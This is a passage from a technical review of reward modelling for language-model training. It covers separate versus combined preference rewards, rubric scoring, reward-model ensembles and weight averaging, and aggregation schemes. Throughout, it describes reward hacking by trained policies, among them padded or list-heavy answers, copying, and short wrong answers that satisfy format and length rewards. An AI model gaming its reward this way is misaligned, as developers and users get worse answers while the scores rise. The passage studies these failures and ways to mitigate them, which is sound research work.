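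Each of the three models contributed something. Without the relevance model, the average answer length grew from 102 to 179 as the policy copied from the passages. Without the factuality model, the share of sentences that this model classified as correct fell from 82.5% to 64.0%. The weights also gave control over the answers. Reducing the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers almost 50% longer, more complete and more factual, but less relevant.

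### Separate verdicts or one informed judgement

Both experiments gave the separate models more detailed labels than the single model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, came closer to giving both approaches the same information. They used a language model to judge responses against a rubric, a list of written criteria for each prompt. They didn't train preference models, but a developer using a rubric faces the same choice between combining separate scores and asking for one overall score.

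Language models used reference answers to write the rubrics, which averaged 7.5 criteria per question. In the "explicit" version, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the score was a weighted average of the verdicts. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and common pitfalls 0.8. In the "implicit" version, the judge received the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 prompts in medicine and a similar number in science. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, which grades health advice, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

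| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, no criteria | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| One rating, with a reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Separate verdicts, criteria by o3-mini | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Separate verdicts, criteria by GPT-4o | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| One rating with criteria by o3-mini | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| One rating with criteria by GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.6% |

A single rating beat separate verdicts in all four comparisons. The HealthBench result is especially striking because the benchmark itself adds up points for separate criteria, which resembles the losing method. The GPQA results are noisier, with standard deviations of 2 to 5 points across four evaluation runs.

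The table also shows that criteria help. The judge's single rating was a much better reward when the judge had a rubric than when it had nothing to refer to, though a reference answer helped almost as much. Scoring the criteria one by one and adding the results didn't help. With o3-mini's criteria, this was hardly better on HealthBench than using no criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues' explanation is that the judge, unlike a fixed set of weights, can balance the criteria differently for each prompt. Suppose a user reports sudden chest pain, and the rubric has one essential criterion (tell the user to call an ambulance), three important ones and one optional one. The weights add up to 3.4. An answer that meets every criterion except the essential one scores 2.4/3.4, or 0.71, while an answer that says only to call an ambulance scores 1/3.4, or 0.29. A judge looking at the whole list can mark the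 first answer down because it is dangerous.

A weighted average also gives the same reward to any two answers whose points add up to the same total, as *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) points out. GRPO then treats them as equally good, even if only one meets the criteria that matter. An overall rating can separate them, but according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), it makes the final score harder to trace back to individual criteria.

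### Newer and larger comparisons

The cleanest replication, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), kept the medical criteria word for word and changed only how the judge's verdicts were converted into a reward. It trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and each result below is an average over three training runs of the 4-billion-parameter model. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness is scored on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

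| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups of criteria, each all-or-nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The overall score won on both measures, including coverage, which the weighted sum rewards most directly. It also won in dialogue, in all three training runs. In science, it recovered only a little of the loss in appropriateness. The criteria there require real derivations, and a long list of such criteria seems to be more than the judge can handle.

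Every method in the table scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained model, so "better" here means gaining coverage while losing less appropriateness. The overall judgement also needs a graded scale. When the judge gave a single pass-or-fail verdict on everything, all the responses in about two-thirds of the groups received the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from those groups.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) also found that one overall rating beat separate verdicts, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Relative to the starting model, accuracy rose by 13.8% with the overall rating and by 9.4% with separate verdicts. Both did worse than rewards the researchers designed to give a stronger signal on difficult prompts.

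Separate scores may still be useful, because a plain weighted sum is a weak way to combine them. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate criteria but accounts for how they depend on one another. If an answer fails a prerequisite, the criteria that rely on it count for less. Replacing the weighted sum with this rule improved results by up to 15.5% in relative terms.

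Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that a single overall score for a rubric gives the policy little indication of which criterion it has improved on. In their method, a frozen copy of the starting model compares responses in pairs on one criterion at a time, and a response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Every 100 steps, the method adds a new criterion and gives it half the total weight. On a fiction-writing benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way beat its starting model in 73.9% of comparisons, compared with 57.5% for a policy trained on overall rubric scores.

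That is a large difference, but besides scoring the criteria separately, the method introduces them gradually and replaces ratings with pairwise comparisons. Any of these three changes could explain the difference. Pairwise comparison seems a strong candidate, since Motwani and colleagues argue that it is easier for judges than giving absolute scores.

Most of the 2026 work I have described prompts a judge instead of training preference models, but *Pragma-VL* (2026) trains reward models for a system that reads images and text. It compares three designs. One produced only an overall score, another learned separate scores first, and a third learned separate scores and their weighted total together. The third predicted preferences most accurately. This suggests that one network can produce separate scores and a good overall judgement, though accuracy on comparisons does not guarantee a better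 policy.

### What a fair test must hold equal

A sum of preference models with fixed weights is equivalent to a single reward, so a fair test must measure whether training the models separately produces a better reward. The labels are the hardest part to equalise between the two approaches. A researcher could match the number of response pairs, the number of verdicts or the cost of collecting them. Wu and colleagues matched annotation time, which is probably closest to what a developer cares about, but the type of label still differed.

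A better design would collect a verdict on every principle for each pair of responses, then train separate models on those verdicts and a single model on their weighted average. Any difference between the resulting policies would then come from using separate models. A second single model, trained on overall verdicts about the same pairs, would show whether labelling by principle helps. The test should also include Williams's control of twelve models for one general preference. Any human labels used to fit the weights should also be available for training the single model.

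Judging each criterion separately can take much more compute than giving each response one overall rating. With 16 responses per prompt and 7.5 criteria per rubric, as in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, separate verdicts require 120 judgements per prompt, while overall ratings require only 16. A test at equal compute should let a developer who chose the overall rating use the difference for a stronger judge or a longer training run.

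Distance from the starting model matters because reward and KL penalty trade off against each other. Multiplying a reward by $c$ has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by $c$. If twelve preference models roughly agree and the program adds their scores without rescaling, the policy will move as if β were a twelfth of its stated value. It may then look better because it has been optimized more strongly for the reward, or worse because it has gone further into reward hacking. Using the same β in both runs does not fix this, so researchers should measure the KL divergence itself and compare the policies at several distances, as Wang and colleagues did for their transformed rewards. A very strong penalty can hide real differences. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a β of 0.04 kept policies close to the untrained model under both rewards tested.

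Both sides of the comparison also have to use the same judge in training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges, and that change alone produced substantially different scores. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied only the training judge and fixed the starting policy, data, optimiser, aggregation rule, checkpoint and final evaluator. A test of separate preference models could use the same plan and vary only the reward's structure.

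The final judge should be independent of both rewards. Wu and colleagues' automatic scores came from the three reward models that had trained one of the two policies, so their human comparisons deserve more weight. Changing the evaluation criteria can reverse a result even when the judge stays the same, as when coverage rose but appropriateness fell. People who have not seen the training criteria should therefore compare the finished answers, and researchers should report the length of the answers alongside these judgments.

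## Do several reward models make reward hacking harder?

Extra reward models help against reward hacking if they delay the decline in the policy's real quality or let the policy reach a higher quality before it declines.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings throughout training would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one smaller model at a time and scored its responses with the gold model. The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

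### The shape of the decline

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They fitted one curve for best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

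$R$ is the improvement in the gold score since the start, and α and β take different values for the two methods. Quality improves faster early on when α is higher, and the gains run out sooner when β is higher. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. It returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

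Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent random noise $Z$. Picking high-scoring responses then partly means picking lucky noise, and if both are normally distributed, the true quality rises by only a fraction of the rise in the score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

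If there is as much noise as real variation in quality, the fraction is one half. This noise slows progress but never lowers quality. The researchers attribute the fall in quality, and therefore β, mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the model keeps rewarding extra length long after it has stopped helping.

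Averaging five reward models with independent noise would cut the noise variance to a fifth and raise the fraction from 50% to 83%. Whether it would also prevent the fall depends on whether the models make the same mistakes about unfamiliar responses.

Larger reward models had a lower β in these experiments, while α hardly changed under reinforcement learning. More comparisons helped too, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, because it limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. (Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.)

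The curve also describes newer methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve fitted win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The effect of data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for it. Their gold model also can't be used to find cases where human judges prefer the wrong answer, because its scores determine which answer counts as right.

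### Same preference or different preferences

A reward model ensemble consists of several models trained for the same preference. They make different mistakes because, for instance, each started from different random weights or was trained on the data in a different order. Suppose a user asks how to get a stain out of a wool jumper, and one of five helpfulness models has learned to favour answers that mention a brand. The other four score such an answer normally, which exposes the error. But if the people who judged the training answers considered only helpfulness, all five models may give a high score to an answer that recommends a dangerous mixture of cleaning products.

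A safety model would catch the dangerous mixture but not the brand error, because answers that mention brands are usually safe. An ensemble therefore protects against a reward that measures the right preferences inaccurately, while models for different preferences protect against a reward that omits one.

Penalising disagreement makes sense in an ensemble because if five helpfulness models disagree about an answer, at least one of them is wrong. But a helpfulness model and a safety model can disagree and both be right, so penalising their disagreement would lower an answer's score for being much better on one preference than on the other.

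A developer can have both protections by training an ensemble for each preference and combining each ensemble's scores before applying the aggregation rule across preferences. Five members for each of Williams's twelve principles would require 60 models. The small sets of extra weights that Williams used would reduce the memory needed, but each response would still have to be scored 60 times.

### Mean, minimum or a penalty for disagreement

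Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ from an ensemble:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{mean}} &= \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \\
R_{\text{min}} &= \min_i R_i \\
R_{\text{penalised}} &= R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \, \mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_k)
\end{aligned}$$

The last rule subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a constant λ. Here is how the rules treat three answers with invented scores from five models, when λ is 0.5:

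| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Exploits one model's error | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.68 |
| Exploits an error all five share | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one because a single score of 7 outweighs four low ones. The minimum and the penalty both rank the good answer above the second. All three rules rank the last answer first because its scores show no sign of a problem. The minimum can also rank a good answer too low because of one undeservedly low score.

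The experiment used Gao and colleagues' design with openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and the reward models 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

When the 44-million-parameter reward models were used to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, gold scores were higher with an ensemble than with a single model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Gold scores did not decline with either kind of label when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or by penalizing variance. They did decline with noisy labels when the ensemble's scores were averaged.

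Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score across the reward models or penalizing their variance reduced the decline in gold score but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced the final gold score.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the reward models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. Training on the mean therefore let the policy drift towards responses that only some of the models scored highly. Ensembles of four or five models worked noticeably better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and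 five.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest an alternative, which is to spend the same money on one larger reward model. Coste and colleagues answer that a larger model needs expensive pretraining, whereas an ensemble only needs several fine-tuned copies of an existing model. This argument is weaker for a developer who already has a larger pretrained model. However, the ensembles also helped when the reward models were larger or had more data, so their benefit isn't limited to making up for a small reward model.

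Random label flips probably make ensembles look better than they would with real raters. The flips favour no particular kind of answer, so the reward models don't learn a consistent mistake from them. But if tired human raters tend to pick the longer answer, every reward model in the ensemble will learn to favour length.

### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries, on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and on a task that rewarded summaries for being factually consistent with their source. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times per task. This produced 25 reward models for each task and size.

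The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out summary comparisons, averaging 71.4% at the largest size, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Training a policy on one of the models made the reward models' rankings diverge further.

The researchers compared ensembles whose five members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. They used the largest reward models to select summaries, and a still larger one to compare the selected summaries with the starting policy's:

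| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean score | 90% |

The pattern was similar in reinforcement learning. The judge's score often fell late in training with single models and with fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, it fell only when the reward models were the smallest size. A second judge, a prompted PaLM 2 model not trained on the comparisons, detected more reward hacking than the first. This suggests that a judge trained on the same labels as the reward models misses some of their errors.

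For Eisenstein and colleagues, the choice of aggregation rule mattered less than in Coste and colleagues' experiment. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. More cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on the summarisation task, so caution may be most useful when the individual models are unreliable. Bradley-Terry scores contain an arbitrary constant that would have made minimums and medians meaningless, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pulled the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

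Even the pretraining ensembles did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking:

- About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were formatted as lists. After training on the ensemble's mean score, about half of the policy's answers were.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original text.
- On the factuality task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

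The human preferences in the summary data partly explain this. Judges liked slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, so every reward model learned both tendencies, and training exaggerated them far beyond anything in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles capture uncertainty about close calls well but tend to underestimate it for unfamiliar inputs. A policy can therefore move to responses that all the members wrongly score highly.

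A reward model for a different preference may do better against such errors. In Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment, the relevance model kept the policy from padding its answers with copied text. Five models of summary quality had failed to catch a similar problem. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Relevance labels penalise unnecessary text directly, whereas retraining a summary-quality model with a new seed does not remove the judges' preference for length.

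Simple statistics show how much shared errors matter. If each of $n$ models has an error with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With ρ at 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models are unbiased, the trained policy's expected true reward approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many models. Flaws that the models share limit what the ensemble can recover. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also supports both of Eisenstein and colleagues' main findings, that different pretraining helps and that shared failures remain despite it.

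### Turning the ensemble into one model

An ensemble of six reward models has to score every response six times. The models can share most of their weights to reduce this computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one language model with three small output layers, each producing its own score, and found that this reduced over-optimisation compared with a single reward model.

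Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, go further and average the weights of the reward models themselves. They fine-tune $M$ copies of the same pretrained model with slightly different settings and data orders, then use the single model

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the full set of weights of reward model $i$. Averaging the weights of two unrelated neural networks would normally produce a useless one. It works here because the copies start from the same pretrained weights and fine-tuning doesn't move them far apart. Over such short distances, the score changes almost linearly with the weights, so the averaged model gives roughly the average of the members' scores.

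A single model made by averaging the reward models' weights can even be better than an ensemble that averages their scores. In a simplified two-layer model, Ramé and colleagues consider a feature that each fine-tuning run learns with probability $p$. Averaging the scores gives the feature a weight proportional to $p$, while averaging the weights makes it proportional to $p^2$, because the feature is scaled by $p$ in each layer. A quirk learned in a fifth of the runs has a weight of 0.2 in the ensemble but only 0.04 in the averaged model, while a feature learned in every run keeps its full weight in both. In a test with 25% of the training labels swapped, the averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries.

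By the same reasoning, weight averaging cannot remove a bias that every run learns. If every run learns to favour long summaries, $p$ is 1 and the averaged model keeps the full preference, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge. The models must also share their pretraining, so weight averaging cannot use differences in pretraining, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Because the averaged model gives only one score, the developer can no longer penalise disagreement between the members.

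Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on summarisation, with training labels from a large PaLM model. A policy trained with an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. The same PaLM model judged these comparisons, so the test could not reveal errors in its labels. WARM also beat an ordinary ensemble, but that ensemble had only two members because a larger one would have required too much computation. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline in performance but did not raise its peak, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate.

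In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create the variety inside a single model. They copy each of the chosen feed-forward layers (a standard component of a language model) into eight parallel versions, called experts. One shared expert processes every token. A small routing network selects which of the other seven to use for each token, so that they can specialise during training. After training, Fu and Xue merge the experts into an ordinary layer by taking a weighted average of their parameters. They fix the shared expert's weight at 0.75 and fit the other experts' weights on 1,000 comparisons.

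The merged model took about 382 milliseconds to score a batch, the same as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four took 1,544. Training it took about two hours, compared with one for the ordinary model and four for the ensemble. In reinforcement learning, its gold score peaked higher than the ordinary model's and remained well above it, although it still declined after the peak. Fu and Xue then had GPT-4.1 nano compare the resulting policies. These are the results for the version that used six of the seven routed experts at a time during training:

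| Policy trained with UMM-RM against a policy trained with | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Ensemble, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The lead over the ensemble's mean is small, and the version that used four experts at a time did worse than that mean, 11.8% to 17.1%. The ordinary reward model may also have been a weak baseline. In a separate accuracy test on Anthropic's helpfulness data, an ordinary model built on the same 1.1-billion-parameter language model agreed with the human choice only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing. Fu and Xue trained their gold model on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have learned the same biases. Their results show that a merged model can match an ensemble at a quarter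 of the scoring time, but are weaker evidence that it resists reward hacking better.

Neither WARM nor UMM-RM gives the developer separate preference models. The members of WARM all learn the same preference, and nobody assigns a particular preference to each expert in UMM-RM.

### A limit for each component

When separate scores measure different preferences, each score can have its own point past which raising it further lowers true quality. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched a reference line in its words, synonyms and phrasing. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. Both rewards were automatic metrics, not preference models. As a stand-in for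 true quality, the researchers used an average of other metrics for the quality and variety of the text.

When the policy trained on only one reward, true quality first rose and then fell. Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "proxy point" for the reward level where the fall begins. They fitted a surface showing true quality for different combinations of the two rewards. Its highest point differed from the combination of the two separate proxy points, because the rewards were correlated and raising one changed how much of the other was useful.

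A weighted sum cannot stop at these levels, because it always pays for more of each reward. A developer can stop training early, but the components may reach their limits at different times. The researchers instead set a target level $\theta_i$ for each average reward $J_i$ and let the weights $\mu_i$ change during training:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i + \eta\,(\theta_i - J_i)$$

Here η is a small step size. A reward's weight rises when the reward is below its target and falls when it is above. The weight can become negative, so that training pushes the reward back down. The policy stays as close to the starting model as it can while meeting the targets.

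This method gave higher true quality than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten trial runs to choose those weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points. It was also more stable when they trained three times as long. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% made the results worse. Targets from the joint surface worked better than the two separate proxy points, which confirms that the limits depend on each other. A version that only required the rewards to reach their targets did almost as well, but its intent score drifted above the useful level.

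Moskovitz and colleagues' method needs separate rewards, because it is impossible to tell from a merged score which component has passed its limit. Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid transformation, which flattens high scores, has a similar but gentler effect. It requires a reference response, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues need some measure of true quality to find the limits.

A search that adjusted the targets during a single training run reduced the computation needed to find them, although it sometimes settled on a combination that was only locally best. With human preferences, the developer would have to pause training and collect new ratings for each set of targets. Two rewards are manageable, but twelve preference models would need twelve targets, and changing any one of them could require changing the others.

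## Can combining sound rewards cause reward hacking?

Training can go wrong even when each reward correctly scores the preference it is meant to measure. Suppose a policy can either work through a hard maths problem or guess. Working through it gives the right answer 30% of the time but always exceeds the length limit. Guessing gives the right answer 5% of the time and always stays within the limit. If a response gets one point for being right and one for staying within the limit, working through the problem scores 0.30 on average and guessing scores 1.05, so training favours guessing.

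The trouble comes from the aggregation rule, which scores a brief wrong answer as highly as a long right one. Correctness is the primary reward here and brevity an auxiliary one, but a plain sum gives them equal weight. Lowering the weight on brevity helps up to a point. Any weight below 0.25 makes working through this problem the better choice, but for a problem the policy can solve only 10% of the time, the weight would have to be below 0.05.

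### Accuracy against format and length

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure from training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on maths problems with GRPO. Each response could earn one point for the right answer, one for the required format (a block of reasoning followed by an answer block) and up to one for length, and these points were added to give the total reward. The length reward was full up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000, where generation stopped.

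Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while its accuracy component fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Responses became much shorter, and wrong answers in the right format soon dominated.

Yuan and colleagues give two reasons. The first, which they call profile aliasing, is that a sum can assign the same total to very different responses. The second, shortcut lock-in, is that once most responses are short and wrong, few groups contain a right answer, so GRPO has little to learn accuracy from. Aliasing explains less, because any rule that outputs a single number gives some very different responses the same score, and the sum still ranks the ideal response highest, with 3 points against 2 for the shortcut. Lock-in is more informative because it suggests why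 a policy might not move from the shortcut to the ideal response.

The two auxiliary rewards, for length and format, also overlapped so much that the accuracy reward was competing with nearly the same reward counted twice. A response that hit the 3,000-token limit lost its length reward and usually its format reward too, because it was cut off before closing its answer block. For each of the four Qwen policies trained for the main comparison, the average format and length scores ended up within one point of each other on a 100-point scale.

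### Weights that follow the weakest reward

The remedy in the paper, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, changes the weights during training. For each reward $i$, it tracks the running mean $\mu_i$, the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the mean, $\Delta_i$. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weights for $K$ rewards are

$$\begin{aligned}
U_i &= \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)\left(1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)\text{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i) \\
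w_i &= K\,\frac{U_i}{\sum_j U_j}
\end{aligned}$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means and softplus$(z) = \log(1+e^z)$, a smooth function that is always positive and rises with $z$. The three factors raise the weight of a reward that is behind the others, unstable, or not improving. The constants $k_s$, λ and $k_p$ control how strongly each factor acts.

Suppose all three rewards are yes-or-no, with mean accuracy stuck at 0.1 and mean format and length rewards stuck at 0.9. With the paper's settings for maths ($k_s = k_p = 5$ and λ = 1), accuracy gets a weight of 2.84 and the other two get 0.08 each. A right answer that breaks the format and length requirements now earns 2.84, while the shortcut of meeting only those two requirements earns 0.16. For yes-or-no rewards, the instability factor depends only on the mean, so it mostly repeats the first factor.

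The table gives the results on Qwen3-4B, averaged over three maths benchmarks:

| Policy | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with equally weighted rewards made the model much worse at maths. Accuracy fell most on AIME, the hardest benchmark, from 26.0% to 6.8%. Adaptive weights raised maths accuracy above its original level, but format and length compliance each dropped by about 25 points, so the overall average fell.

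The fixed-weight run was trained to maximise the quantity in that last column, and it has the higher score there. So it is hard to say that the policy was trapped in a poor solution by the standard of its own reward. The outcome counts as reward hacking because accuracy matters more than format in a maths answer. Nearly any developer would agree with that, but the equal weights didn't reflect it.

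Yuan and colleagues tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other two rewards, which raised accuracy only to 45.9%. This leaves open whether a better fixed weight would have been enough, because under those weights a right answer that breaks both other requirements scores 1.5 points, the same as the shortcut. They report no run with a larger fixed weight on accuracy or with accuracy as the only reward. The latter would be a natural comparison, since the adaptive method can put almost all the weight on accuracy.

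The main results also come from single runs, and the default settings gave the highest average accuracy of any the researchers tried. Other settings averaged between 54.5% and 59.1%, far above the result with equal weights but sometimes slightly below the untrained model. The adaptive method seems to prevent the collapse reliably, but it is less clear whether it also teaches the model much maths.

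Equal weights don't always cause this failure. With PPO instead of GRPO, they left accuracy at 54.3%, close to its starting value. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, a weaker base model, equal weights raised accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, and adaptive weights raised it to 18.6% with about 97% compliance on both format and length.

A similar problem appeared when the rewards were correctness and citation quality. One response cited a passage that contained the answer, "Rob Davies", but the response itself described a government department and didn't name him. On one set of questions, training Llama 3.1 8B with equal weights raised citation quality from 38.9 to 71.7 and lowered correctness from 21.7 to 14.8. Adaptive weights gave 77.0 and 65.3, respectively.

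Only one of the paper's experiments used learned preference scores, for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. These scores rose together under equal weights, and adaptive weights improved the average by only about half a point. When preference models mostly agree, a policy is unlikely to improve on an easy reward while neglecting a hard one. However, the same reward model supplied both the training scores and the test scores, so the experiment couldn't have detected a policy that raised all three scores without writing better responses.

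### A proof that the easier reward wins

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse the problem with a simplified version of GRPO. The policy faces one prompt and chooses among three actions. One earns nothing. The others aim for the primary or the auxiliary reward, and both rewards are yes-or-no:

| Action | Earns both | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
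| Auxiliary-seeking | $\eta$ | $1-\eta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Primary-seeking | $\eta$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

Here η measures how compatible the rewards are, and ρ is the chance that a response succeeds at the primary task when it doesn't earn both rewards.

Theorem 1 covers every aggregation rule $f$ that treats the two rewards alike, never decreases when either reward increases, and gives a higher reward for one success than for none. If η and ρ are both below 1, the average GRPO update drives the probability of the auxiliary-seeking action towards 1, even if the policy initially strongly favours the primary-seeking action.

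The reason is a gap in average reward between the auxiliary-seeking and the primary-seeking action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{prim}}[f] = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

We can see where this comes from by comparing the two actions under the same random draws. With probability η, both actions earn both rewards. Otherwise, the auxiliary-seeking action always earns one reward, while the primary-seeking action earns one only with probability ρ. The auxiliary-seeking action therefore always earns at least as much as the primary-seeking action, and sometimes more. Since a response's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises, the auxiliary-seeking action also has the higher average advantage, whatever the other responses in the group are.

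The rest of the proof accounts for GRPO updating an action more when the policy samples it more often, which can let a common action gain probability faster for a while despite a lower advantage. Li and colleagues calculated an example with ρ at 0.9 and η at 0.1, starting with the primary-seeking action at 45% and the auxiliary-seeking one at 5%. The primary-seeking action gained at first, but the auxiliary-seeking one eventually overtook it and reached 99% after about 10,000 updates, even though the gap under a plain sum is only 0.09. With some other values of η and ρ, the takeover took about a million updates, so the theorem doesn't imply that a training run of ordinary length will collapse.

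It also doesn't say that the outcome is bad. The auxiliary-seeking action really does have the higher average reward under the rule. Whether the developer loses by it depends on the true reward, meaning what the developer actually wants. If that is the primary reward alone, the developer loses whenever ρ is above 0. If the developer values the two rewards at $w_P$ and $w_A$, the loss occurs only when

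$$\rho\, w_P > w_A$$

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the example above, the primary-seeking action has a true value of 0.83 and the auxiliary-seeking action 0.19. A developer who valued the two rewards equally would lose nothing.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

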